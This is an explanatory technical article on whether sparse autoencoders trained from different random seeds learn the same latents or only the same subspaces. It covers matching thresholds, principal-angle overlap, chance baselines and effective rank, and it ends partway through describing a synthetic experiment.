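# Do sparse autoencoders that learn different latents still find the same subspaces?

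## What does it mean for two dictionaries to disagree latent by latent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one. A language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and changes that vector layer by layer. The vector at a given layer is the model's activation there. Its individual coordinates are hard to interpret because each one often responds in many unrelated contexts. An SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person could name, such as base64 text or adverbs of frequency.

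A second SAE trained on the same activations largely fails to find the same directions as the first. This conflicts with what many researchers have hoped, that SAEs uncover the model's own directions, because two SAEs should then find the same ones. How much they disagree depends on what counts as finding the same direction.

### The parts of an SAE

Write x for an activation vector and F for the number of latents, the SAE's units, which is usually many times the number of coordinates in x. The encoder computes one number per latent, and the decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the activation:

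z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Here z_j is the activation of latent j (how strongly it fires), and d_j is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Decoder directions have length 1 by convention. The SAE's dictionary is the full set of these directions. Each z_j is never negative, so a latent can add its direction but cannot subtract it.

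The function σ and the training loss together keep most of the z_j at zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most common ways to do this. A ReLU SAE replaces negative values with zero and minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_F). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the total activation, and the researcher has to tune its weight λ. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error, so the researcher directly chooses how many latents are active on each token.

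Neither loss depends on the order of the latents. Shuffling a trained SAE's latents the same way in the encoder and decoder leaves its function and dictionary unchanged. Latent 17 in one run therefore has no special relation to latent 17 in another, so a comparison has to begin by matching latents across the runs.

### Matching rules and the 0.7 threshold

The usual measure is the cosine between two latents' decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest method matches each latent in the first dictionary to the one in the second with the closest direction, so several latents may end up with the same partner. The alternative is to use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. This is cleaner but computationally demanding. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, an AI research group,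 it takes eight hours and over 300 GB of memory for two dictionaries of 131,000 latents.

In practice, the choice of rule seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and 97.8% of the latents matched by either rule were matched by both.

Both rules always return a partner, even a poor one, so researchers add a floor, usually a cosine of 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees). This floor is strict in a space of several hundred dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using dictionaries of 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions. They rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence with the other, and no match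 passed the 0.7 floor.

So a match above the floor is very unlikely to be luck, but the floor is much less informative about what falls below it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used a floor of 0.7 for SAEs on the language model GPT-2, comparing dictionaries of different sizes rather than different seeds. They used 0.4 for a pair of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Both values came from exploratory analysis. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents for which matching by encoder and matching by decoder give different partners.

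Some papers report an average cosine instead of counting the pairs above a floor. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, match latents one to one and take the mean absolute cosine over all pairs, which is about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. A mean this high is compatible with a low share of matched latents. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and half 0.65, the mean would be 0.80, but half the latents would still be unmatched.

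### The result that needs explaining

Paulo and Belrose (2026) give the clearest demonstration of disagreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which first appeared in 2025. They trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights, so any difference between two runs must come from the initialization.

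Their criterion is stricter than requiring a decoder cosine of 0.7. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and count two latents as shared only if both runs pair them and the cosine is at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. They found that 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs of about 32,000 latents on a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% between SAEs of 131,000 latents on a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B.

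The cosines on Pythia fall into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs. That supports treating "shared" and "unpaired" as different conditions rather than as two ends of a smooth scale. The exact percentage still depends partly on the criterion and can change a good deal with it. EleutherAI also tried a looser criterion, which drops the cosine floor and requires only that the encoder and decoder assignments agree. Even then, over 30% of latents remained different in a 131,000-latent SAE on Pythia.

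The rate of disagreement also depends on how the SAEs are trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active latents per token, and more overlap with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed better than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had earlier described their training as robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU, which may explain the difference. Lim and colleagues, working on an even smaller Pythia model, found that 64% of latents had a match in both of two other runs when 64 latents fired per token, and only 3% when 256 did. Gerasimov and colleagues, with 96 seeds on GPT-2, report that a latent reappears in about three quarters of the other runs on average.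 The 30% figure applies to one large TopK dictionary under a demanding definition, not to SAEs in general.

A match also doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same job. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, worked with vision models, removing a latent and, separately, its one-to-one partner from another seed. The two removals had nearly the same effect on the model's output for between 12% and 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. Those pairs include poor matches because Li set no minimum cosine. Lim and colleagues did apply the 0.7 minimum, on language models, and found that partners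 mostly fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. A high decoder cosine is a decent sign that two latents are the same, but a low one is harder to interpret.

### Four things an unmatched latent could be

Most literally, two dictionaries disagree when one has a latent for a direction that the other lacks. Leask and colleagues give an example from two GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes. The larger has a latent for the phrase "make sure"; the nearest latents in the smaller have cosine similarities of around 0.3 with it, and the smaller SAE's reconstruction is considerably worse on text where that latent fires. Two dictionaries of equal size could differ in the same way, each covering rare features that the other misses. A dictionary lacks a direction, in this sense, if it has no latent or small group of latents for it, even though 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions can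 usually reach every point of the space if enough latents combine.

A second possible explanation is a change of basis, where both runs cover the same subspace (a plane or higher-dimensional flat region through the origin) but use different axes for it. Lim and colleagues note that no subspace of two or more dimensions has a unique set of perpendicular axes. If the activations fill the subspace without favouring any axes, neither set of axes is wrong.

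The runs may also divide the same content among their latents differently. Leask and colleagues describe a base64 latent from earlier work that becomes three latents in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. They also describe the opposite case, in which separate latents for "blue" and "square" are replaced by a single latent for "blue square". Both examples compare dictionaries of different sizes, but two runs of the same size could also differ by splitting some latents and merging others. Decoder cosines cannot detect some splits. In an idealised model from Suvorikova and colleagues, one latent becomes several that keep its exact direction and divide up the inputs on which it fired. Every decoder cosine is then 1, but the similarity between the original latent's firing pattern and each part's falls to the square root of that part's share of the energy, or 0.707 for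 an even split in two.

Finally, the latent could be noise, a leftover of the initial weights that reflects little or nothing in the model. Dead latents, which never fire, are an obvious source, but they don't explain all the instability. In the 256-active SAEs of Lim and colleagues, only 21% of latents fired often enough to count as live, and only about 16% of those were stable. Lim and colleagues also found that latents with few close neighbours in their own dictionary recur less often. They suggest that these latents may be accidents of initialisation, though the correlation doesn't establish the cause. Paulo and Belrose, however, found unpaired latents with good descriptions, which is evidence that not all of them are noise. One fires on abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations. Its description let a language model tell firing from non-firing text with 86.5%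 accuracy, yet its similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10.

### How one subspace can produce no matches

A change of basis can defeat the matching rule completely, and three dimensions are enough to show it. Suppose the first run has three latents with perpendicular unit directions a, b and c. The second run has these instead:

u = (2a − b + 2c)/3

v = (2a + 2b − c)/3

w = (−a + 2b + 2c)/3

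Each vector has length 1, since (4 + 4 + 1)/9 = 1, and the vectors are perpendicular. The products of the coefficients of u and v, for example, sum to (4 − 2 − 2)/9 = 0. The cosines between the two runs' latents are the coefficients.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.667 |
| v | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| w | −0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The best cosine in every row and every column is 0.667, so no latent in either run has a match at 0.7. Yet the two sets have the same span, meaning that adding and scaling the latents in either set, with any signs, gives the same vectors. For example, the first run's a equals (2u + 2v − w)/3 in terms of the second run's latents, and b and c follow similarly. The best cosines can fall further in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, axes whose coefficients are all plus or minus one half bring every best cosine down to 0.5.

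A span allows negative coefficients, but an SAE's activations cannot be negative. The second run cannot recover a exactly, because that requires a negative amount of w. Its best approximation is (2u + 2v)/3, which uses two latents where the first run used one and leaves a ninth of the squared length of a unexplained. If a, b and c typically fire one at a time in the real data, the second dictionary is worse. The two are equally good only if the data have no such preferred axes. Two runs can therefore have the same span without describing the data equally well.

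Merging latents is different, and whether a merge passes the threshold depends arbitrarily on how many latents are merged and where the threshold is set. Suppose the second run replaces a and b with one latent, (a + b)/√2. Its cosine with each is 0.707, which just passes. Under the best-cosine rule, a and b both match this latent. Under one-to-one assignment, only one of them can, and the other has to be paired with a different latent. If the second run instead merges all three into (a + b + c)/√3, the cosine with each drops to 0.577 and none of them matches, even though the merged latent is still an exact sum of equal positive amounts of the originals. A floor of 0.71 would have rejected both merges, while a floor of 0.4, as for the Gemma SAEs, would have accepted an even merge of up to six latents. Unlike a change of basis, a merge also loses information, because the merged direction lies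 in the span of a, b and c but they can't be recovered from it.

A new direction can get the same score as a rotated one. Let e be a unit vector perpendicular to a, b and c, and take the latent (2a + √5e)/3. Its highest cosine with the first run's three latents is 0.667, the same as for u, v and w, but five ninths of its squared length lies outside the span of a, b and c. The cosine to the nearest latent therefore cannot distinguish a new direction from a change of basis; that requires a comparison with several of the other run's latents at once. Gerasimov and colleagues ask whether, when a latent in a real SAE fails to reappear, its direction is absent from the new dictionary or the new dictionary represents the same region in a different basis. Splits, merges and noise are also possible explanations, so the question is which of these account for the unmatched latents in real dictionaries.

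## How is subspace agreement measured, and how much of it comes for free?

Principal angles are the standard way to compare the subspaces spanned by two sets of latents. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace, so there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. For example, two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0 and their second is the angle between the planes.

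A single matrix product gives all the angles. Let d be the number of coordinates in an activation. Let the columns of A be p perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and the columns of B be q perpendicular unit vectors that span the second. Each entry of AᵀB is the cosine between a column of A and a column of B. The singular values of AᵀB, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its own perpendicular axes, are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Subspace overlap is the mean of their squares:

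overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_m)/m, where m is the smaller of p and q

The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger and 0 if the two are orthogonal. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, use it to test whether a transformer keeps independent parts of its data in separate subspaces, not to compare SAE seeds. They note that the overlap also equals the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB divided by m, and that it doesn't depend on the basis chosen for each subspace.

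In the three-dimensional example, AᵀB is the table of cosines between a, b, c and u, v, w. The squares in each row sum to 4/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 1, so the overlap is 3/3 = 1, even though no latent has a match with cosine 0.7 or higher. Overlap also distinguishes u, v and w from the partly new latent (2a + √5e)/3, which has the same best cosine as they do but an overlap of only 4/9 with the span of a, b and c.

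The columns of A and B have to be perpendicular, but the decoder directions of an SAE usually aren't. If two latents in a run both pointed almost exactly along a, using them directly would double-count the agreement about a. Researchers therefore put a group's decoder directions side by side in a matrix X and compute its singular value decomposition. This gives a perpendicular basis for the span, ordered by how much of the group's total squared length lies along each basis direction.

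### Effective rank and captured variance

Overlap weights every dimension of a span equally. Two nearly parallel latents still span a plane, and the second dimension of that plane counts as much as the first. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of SAEs on a model that predicts protein structures, keeps every direction whose singular value exceeds 10⁻⁸, a threshold so low that almost any angle between two latents adds a second dimension.

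Effective rank is a way to count dimensions without this problem. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it as a real-valued extension of ordinary rank, which can only be a whole number. Gerasimov and colleagues apply it to decoder directions. If the singular values of X are s₁, s₂ and so on, divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then compute

effective rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

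Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. Singular values of 1, 1 and 0.01 give 2.06, although the ordinary rank is 3. Effective rank measures roughly how many dimensions a group of latents spans, but not which ones. The unstable latents from two runs could each have an effective rank of 100 and lie in entirely different parts of a 768-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues measure the location separately. They take the top r singular directions of a group of latents in run 1, and ask how much of the corresponding group in run 2 lies in the subspace those directions span:

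captured variance = ‖P₁(r)X₂‖² / ‖X₂‖²

Here P₁(r) projects vectors onto the r-dimensional subspace from run 1, X₂ holds the decoder directions from run 2, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Decoder directions have length 1, so the result is the share of a direction's squared length that falls inside the subspace, averaged over the directions from run 2. The "variance" is that of the decoder directions, not the activations, so a latent that fires on one token in a million counts as much as one that fires constantly.

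The score is easier to interpret alongside two reference values. The first is the score of a random r-dimensional subspace, which averages r/d. The second is the score of run 2's own top r directions, which is the highest any subspace of that size can reach. All three values reach 1 when r equals d, so a high score at large r is weak evidence of agreement, and plotting the score over many values of r is much more informative than reporting it at one.

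### The chance level

The expected overlap of unrelated subspaces follows from a short calculation. Let P_A and P_B be the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. The sum of squared entries of AᵀB equals the trace of P_A P_B, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries, so the overlap is Tr(P_A P_B)/m. Now suppose that the second subspace is random, with no direction more likely than any other. The average of P_B must then treat all directions alike, which makes it a multiple of the identity matrix. A projection onto q dimensions has trace q, and the identity has trace d, so the multiple is q/d. The expected trace of P_A P_B is therefore (q/d) times the trace of P_A, or pq/d. Dividing by the smaller of p and q leaves

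chance level = max(p, q)/d

*Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) gives this proof for subspaces of equal dimension and confirms it with simulated pairs in 2,048 dimensions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) applies the general formula to SAEs. Only one of the two subspaces has to be random for the formula to hold.

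In Delisle and Tan's SAEs on GPT-2, where d is 768, one group of latents spans 455 dimensions. The chance level of overlap for two unrelated subspaces of that size is 455/768 = 0.592. Any two 455-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 455 + 455 − 768 = 142 dimensions, so their overlap can't fall below 142/455, or 0.31. For comparable groups in nine models, Delisle and Tan's chance levels range from 0.029 in Pythia 6.9B to 0.686 in Pythia 70M. A raw overlap of 0.5 would therefore be strong agreement in Pythia 6.9B but worse than chance in Pythia 70M.

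Rescaling puts such scores on a common footing:

rescaled overlap = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance)

The rescaled score is 0 at the chance level and 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. Delisle and Tan observed an overlap of 0.683 for the GPT-2 group, which rescales to 0.091/0.408, or 0.22. Two 455-dimensional subspaces that had 188 dimensions (about 41%) exactly in common and were otherwise random would also score 0.22, so the score is not the fraction of dimensions shared. The rescaling corrects for size, and it is fairly conservative when the subspaces are large.

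Statistical significance is not much help here. A researcher can simulate the chance distribution by filling a d × p matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and taking the span of its columns, which *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) describes as a standard way to draw a uniformly random subspace. For two 455-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions, the overlaps scatter around 0.592 with a standard deviation below 0.001. An observed overlap of 0.60 would be about ten standard deviations above chance, but the difference would be too small to matter. A more important problem is that uniformly random subspaces are usually the wrong comparison for real SAEs.

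### Agreement that needs no shared features

Agreement by chance is most extreme when whole dictionaries are compared. The main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues have 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension. Any 768 latents span the entire space unless one of them is a linear combination of the others, so two such dictionaries normally have an overlap of exactly 1, as would two dictionaries of random directions. Every unmatched latent is therefore a linear combination of the other run's latents, but so is any other direction in the space, so this isn't evidence that the two runs learned similar structure.

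Keeping only the unstable latents doesn't solve this. Between 8% and 10% of the latents are unstable in that setting, or roughly 1,300 to 1,600 per run. That is still well over 768, so their full span would normally be the whole space again. This is a good reason to compare the leading singular directions, as Gerasimov and colleagues do, rather than the full spans.

Smaller groups can still overlap heavily by chance, and the average doesn't show how close some of their directions are. Aubrun (2021) observed in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* that the principal angles between two random subspaces that each fill half the dimensions become uniformly distributed between 0 and 90 degrees as the dimension grows. In 768 dimensions, two random 384-dimensional subspaces would have about 38 principal angles below 9 degrees, each with a cosine of about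 0.99 or more. A list of the smallest principal angles can therefore suggest strong agreement between unrelated subspaces.

The formula also assumes that latents could point in any direction, but an SAE learns directions that help to rebuild the activations, and activations vary much more along some directions than others. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most. If two groups of latents lie in the same high-variance part of the space, the d in the chance formula should be the dimension of that part. For GPT-2, if both groups avoided the same 100 or so of the 768 dimensions, the apparently above-chance result would be no better than chance, because two random 455-dimensional subspaces within the remaining 666 dimensions have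 an expected overlap of 455/666 = 0.683, the same as the measured figure.

How much a favoured direction matters depends on the measure. If two p-dimensional subspaces both contain PC1, that direction contributes 1/p to the overlap, which is half for a pair of planes but about 0.002 for a pair of 455-dimensional subspaces. For a large group, a milder preference spread over several hundred directions inflates overlap more than a single dominant direction does. Captured variance, however, weights directions by how strongly the latents align with them. If many latents align with PC1, PC1 can account for a substantial part of the score at small r.

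The last source of free agreement is that both SAEs reconstruct the same data. For one activation x, let m be the bias plus what the matched latents add in run 1, n what the unmatched latents add, and e the reconstruction error. Use primes for run 2. Then

x = m + n + e = m′ + n′ + e′

n − n′ = (m′ − m) + (e′ − e)

If the matched latents contribute the same in both runs and the errors are small, the right-hand side is close to zero. On every token, the unmatched latents in the two runs must then sum to nearly the same vector, even if the individual latents differ. Each run's sum lies in the span of its unmatched latents, so the two spans will tend to agree wherever the remainder is large.

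*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a related result for small sets of latents that fire together. Each set spans a flat patch that the SAE uses to approximate one region of the data. If two SAEs both have low reconstruction error and the patches within each are well separated, their patches for the same region must be similar. This agreement comes from both SAEs having to fit the same data, so it isn't evidence that either has found the model's own features there.

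It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice, because the equation forces agreement only when the remainder is large compared with the terms on the right. The TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues explain 89.2% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, leaving an error of 10.8%. The same paper finds that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction. If the unmatched latents add no more than the error, the two remainders can be quite different, unless both SAEs make the same errors, so that e and e′ cancel. Li's ablation results on vision models showed that the matched latents don't contribute identically either. A test of subspace agreement therefore has to compare the sizes of n − n′, n and the errors directly, rather than assume that shared reconstruction does or doesn't explain the result.

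### Why equal spans do not mean equal codes

An SAE's code for a token is the list of its latents' activations. Two dictionaries can have the same span and still require different codes for the same vector. In the three-dimensional example, a was a single latent in the first run, but writing it in terms of the second run's latents took three coefficients, one of them negative. Overlap doesn't measure this difference because it allows any number of coefficients, of any sign.

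Overlap ignores the signs of latents because it squares the cosines. For example, a dictionary with latents −a, −b and −c has the same span as one with latents a, b and c, so their overlap is 1. But if activations are non-negative, the only vector both dictionaries can produce is zero. The ordinary matching rule handles this case better, since the cosine between a and −a is −1, which is below the 0.7 threshold.

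Sparsity matters even where signs don't. Suppose a token contains 64 features, each from a different three-dimensional block like the one in the example, and the SAE can have 64 latents active. A dictionary aligned with the features represents all 64 exactly. A dictionary rotated like u, v and w needs two latents per feature, so it covers only 32 features and still leaves a ninth of the squared length of each of those 32 unexplained. The two dictionaries have the same span but very different reconstruction errors. Showing that two runs chose equally good bases therefore requires comparing their reconstruction at the same sparsity as well as their overlap.

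Equal decoder directions don't guarantee equal codes either, as the proof by Suvorikova and colleagues showed, and Li gives a formula for the size of the mismatch. Take two latents, and measure the squared difference between what they add to the activations, relative to the squared size of what the first one adds. The result is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ the cosine between their activations across tokens, and r the ratio of the overall sizes of those activations. If the directions are identical and the latents fire equally strongly overall, c and r are both 1 and the expression becomes 2 − 2ρ. Activation patterns with a cosine of 0.8 then give a difference of 0.4, even though the decoder comparison is perfect.

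As a sanity check, Li also copied each SAE and shuffled the copy's encoder rows among its latents, leaving every decoder direction in place. The copy has the same dictionary as the original, so any comparison of the two dictionaries' spans would give 1. But no latent and its counterpart in the copy passed the ablation comparison, even though the test allowed a squared difference of up to a quarter of the original effect.

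### What a convincing test has to control for

It helps to test the measure first on cases with known answers. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* does this with TopK SAEs from three seeds, trained on activations with 384 coordinates. A rotated basis of a fixed plane scores 1.00, a random subspace scores about its dimension divided by 384, and adding noise to a copy of a subspace lowers the score smoothly. For a reference group of 20 latents associated with amino acids, the overlap with their counterparts in other seeds is 0.85 when they are matched by decoder cosine, but 0.36 when they are matched by correlation in firing.

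That gap shows how much the choice of counterparts matters. It is partly circular to choose latents because their decoder directions are close and then measure how close their decoder spans are. Any null should therefore repeat the selection step, so that random latents are also matched with their best counterparts. Selecting by firing pattern avoids this circularity but may pick latents that fire together yet write in different directions.

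Every measure in this section depends on group size, so group size needs its own control. The chance level rises with the dimension of the larger subspace, and effective rank cannot exceed the number of latents. For effective rank, Gerasimov and colleagues randomly subsample every group to the size of the smallest and average over 50 subsamples. The equivalent for overlap is to repeatedly draw a random subset of latents from each run, as large as that run's unmatched group, and compute the overlap of the two subsets. If each subset is a tenth of its dictionary, the two will contain few matched pairs, so their overlap will mostly reflect the region that latents in general occupy. If the unmatched groups overlap no more than these random subsets do, they share no subspace beyond that general region.

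Comparing against random subsets of real latents still doesn't show how much of that common region comes from the data's overall shape. Measuring this requires a null with the same covariance as the activations, meaning how much they vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. A version that takes little compute draws random vectors from a Gaussian with that covariance, scales them to length 1 and treats them as a dictionary. A more demanding version trains SAEs on such Gaussian data from several seeds. Li trained SAEs of this kind as a control for the ablation comparison. On a layer of the vision model SigLIP, they left 10.6% of the layer's variance unexplained, against 9.6% for SAEs trained on the real activations, although these figures don't account for how many latents each SAE used per token. Covariance alone is evidently enough for an SAE to explain most of the layer's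 variance, so agreement between SAEs trained on real activations is interesting only to the extent that it exceeds the agreement between SAEs trained on the Gaussian data.

Stable latents provide the high-end comparison, but the result depends on how they are sampled. If each matched pair has one latent in each group, the overlap will be high by selection, because latents count as stable when they match across runs. This gives a practical ceiling. Drawing the stable latents separately in each run breaks up most of the pairs and gives a fairer benchmark for unmatched latents, which have no partners. The groups should still have the same number of latents, and the researcher should report their effective ranks, because latents crowded into fewer dimensions can be easier to capture with the same r.

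## Do unmatched latents from different seeds span the same subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues have run the most direct test of this question. They conclude that unstable latents do not recur individually but occupy a subspace that does, which would make much of the disagreement between seeds a matter of basis choice. They have good evidence that the latents that almost never reappear lie in the same broad region of activation space in every run. It is much less clear that these latents are different bases for the same features, and the geometric analysis excludes most of the latents that go unmatched in a typical pair of runs.

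### How often a latent reappears

The main experiment uses 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. Each SAE was trained on a billion tokens of web text, using activations from GPT-2's residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) at layer 7. All runs used the same activations in the same order, so only the initial weights differ.

Gerasimov and colleagues take one run as an anchor and compare each of its latents with those in the other 95 runs. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of those runs that contain a match, meaning a latent whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call a latent unstable if its rate is at most 5% (matches in no more than four runs) and stable if its rate is at least 95% (matches in 91 or more).

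The rates cluster at both ends of the range. About 52% of latents are stable, 9.8% are unstable, and the mean rate is about 0.75. A second table in the same paper lists 44.7% and 8.0% for what looks like the same configuration, so these shares are approximate. The other 38% of latents fall between the cutoffs. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this middle range as sparsely populated, which is true relative to the two peaks. For the overall mean to be 0.75, the latents in this range must average roughly 0.60 to 0.65.

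A control experiment suggests that the high rates reflect something GPT-2 learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable. The unstable share also varies between models and layers. At the same dictionary size, it is 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3.1% at layer 10, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The geometric results below all come from layer 7 of GPT-2.

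### How many dimensions the unstable latents use

Since the unstable latents are numerous enough to span the whole space, Gerasimov and colleagues compare effective ranks instead, using groups of equal size.

| Group | Other runs with a match | Effective rank ÷ 768 | Effective rank in dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at most 0.01 | 0 of 95 | 0.587 | 451 |
| Rate at most 0.05 | 4 or fewer | 0.649 | 498 |
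| Rate at least 0.95 | 91 or more | 0.808 | 621 |
| Rate at least 0.99 | 95 of 95 | 0.804 | 617 |

The effective ranks of the unstable groups are 20% to 27% lower than those of the stable groups. The groups are the same size and the reported uncertainties are at most 0.006, so the unstable latents do spread across effectively fewer dimensions.

For comparison, a standard calculation from random-matrix theory gives a score of about 0.80 on this measure for 768 independent random directions in 768 dimensions, and about 0.88 for 1,024. The paper doesn't give the common group size, but it must be at least about 620, because a group's effective rank cannot exceed its number of latents. It also can't exceed the size of the unstable group, which has 1,300 to 1,600 latents. The stable latents may therefore be about as spread out as random directions, while the unstable ones are clearly more concentrated.

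Still, 450 to 500 dimensions is around 60% of the whole space, far more than the small plane that "a different basis for the same subspace" suggests. An effective rank of 450 could also come from different arrangements. The latents might spread evenly over one subspace of about 450 dimensions, use all 768 dimensions unevenly, or lie in hundreds of separate planes whose dimensions add up to a large total. The last arrangement would fit the change-of-basis explanation best, since each plane could have its own arbitrary axes, but a single effective rank for the whole group cannot distinguish it from the other two.

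### Whether the region is the same in every run

Effective rank measures a region's size but not its location, so Gerasimov and colleagues use two further tests. In the first, they train a logistic regression classifier to predict whether a latent is unstable from its decoder direction alone. The classifier compares a weighted sum of the direction's coordinates with a threshold. They then apply the trained classifier to the latents of another run.

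The classifier works nearly as well across runs as within a run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of latents it labels unstable that really are, levels off at about 0.73 for latents that never reappear and 0.67 for those with a rate of at most 0.1. Labeling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2, so decoder directions carry a lot of information about stability, and the similar scores across runs show that this information is the same in each run.

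Part of this transfer is expected, though. The stable latents of the second run are near-copies of those in the first, so the classifier was effectively trained on most of its negative examples. The unstable latents have no such copies, so finding them in a new run is evidence that the classifier generalizes.

But a linear classifier is poor at detecting subspaces. If a direction lies in a subspace, so does its opposite, yet the classifier's weighted sum gives the two opposite scores. It therefore could not detect latents scattered evenly around a subspace. The classifier must be picking up a tendency of unstable latents to point towards the same side of some direction in every run. That tendency is reproducible, but it doesn't show that the latents span the same subspace.

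The second test, captured variance, addresses the span more directly. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the cross-run score with the score for each run's own leading directions, over all pairs of runs and many values of r. The cross-run curves closely follow the within-run curves for both stable and unstable latents. This is nearly guaranteed for the stable latents, because they are the same in both runs, but for the unstable ones it is the strongest evidence in the paper that different seeds learn something in common.

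Two dictionaries can agree on spans more easily than on latents, because identical latents guarantee identical spans but not the reverse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders tests of how similarly two models represent the same inputs by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. By the same reasoning, comparing spans is a weaker test than comparing latents, so agreement on spans matters only to the extent that it exceeds what a weak test would give anyway.

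Gerasimov and colleagues include a random-subspace baseline for their synthetic experiment but not for the language-model curves. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture 500/768, or 65%, of any set of decoder directions, so a high score at that size is weak evidence by itself that the latents span the same subspace.

Comparing the two curves partly makes up for the missing baseline. With two unrelated sets of 768 random directions, the leading 384 singular directions of one set capture about 89% of that set's squared length, because they fit its chance variation, but only 50% of the other set's. Unrelated latents would therefore leave a wide gap between the within-run and cross-run curves. If the curves are close, the unstable latents of different runs must be concentrated in many of the same directions.

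Unstable latents from different seeds could span the same subspace simply because all latents favour its directions. A comparison with random subsets of the other run's latents would show whether this is so. The lower effective rank and the classifier both separate unstable latents from the rest, which suggests that a preference shared by all latents doesn't fully explain the overlap. It is still unknown how much of the agreement in the curves is specific to unstable latents.

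Without a baseline, readers can mistake chance similarity for agreement between seeds. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs trained with limited compute whose reconstruction had apparently converged, yet the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. The risk is greater for large subspaces, which overlap much more by chance.

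Two studies that do give a chance level for subspaces find only partial agreement. Delisle and Tan compared groups of latents with unusually strong alignment to PC1. The overlap between seeds was above the level for random subspaces in all nine models, but the rescaled overlap was only about 0.19 to 0.42. These groups aren't sets of unmatched latents, and choosing them by their alignment to PC1 builds in a shared direction, so the result is only indirect evidence about the claim.

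*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a protein model, gives weaker support for shared subspaces. Groups of latents that respond to structural motifs have an overlap of 0.13 with the latents that fire most like them in other seeds, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid latents. In a 384-dimensional space, an overlap of 0.13 is above chance only for groups that span fewer than 50 dimensions.

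### What the synthetic model demonstrates

Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset to test whether a shared subspace is enough to produce unstable latents. The dataset has 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features, each with a coefficient of 1. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations, using several seeds.

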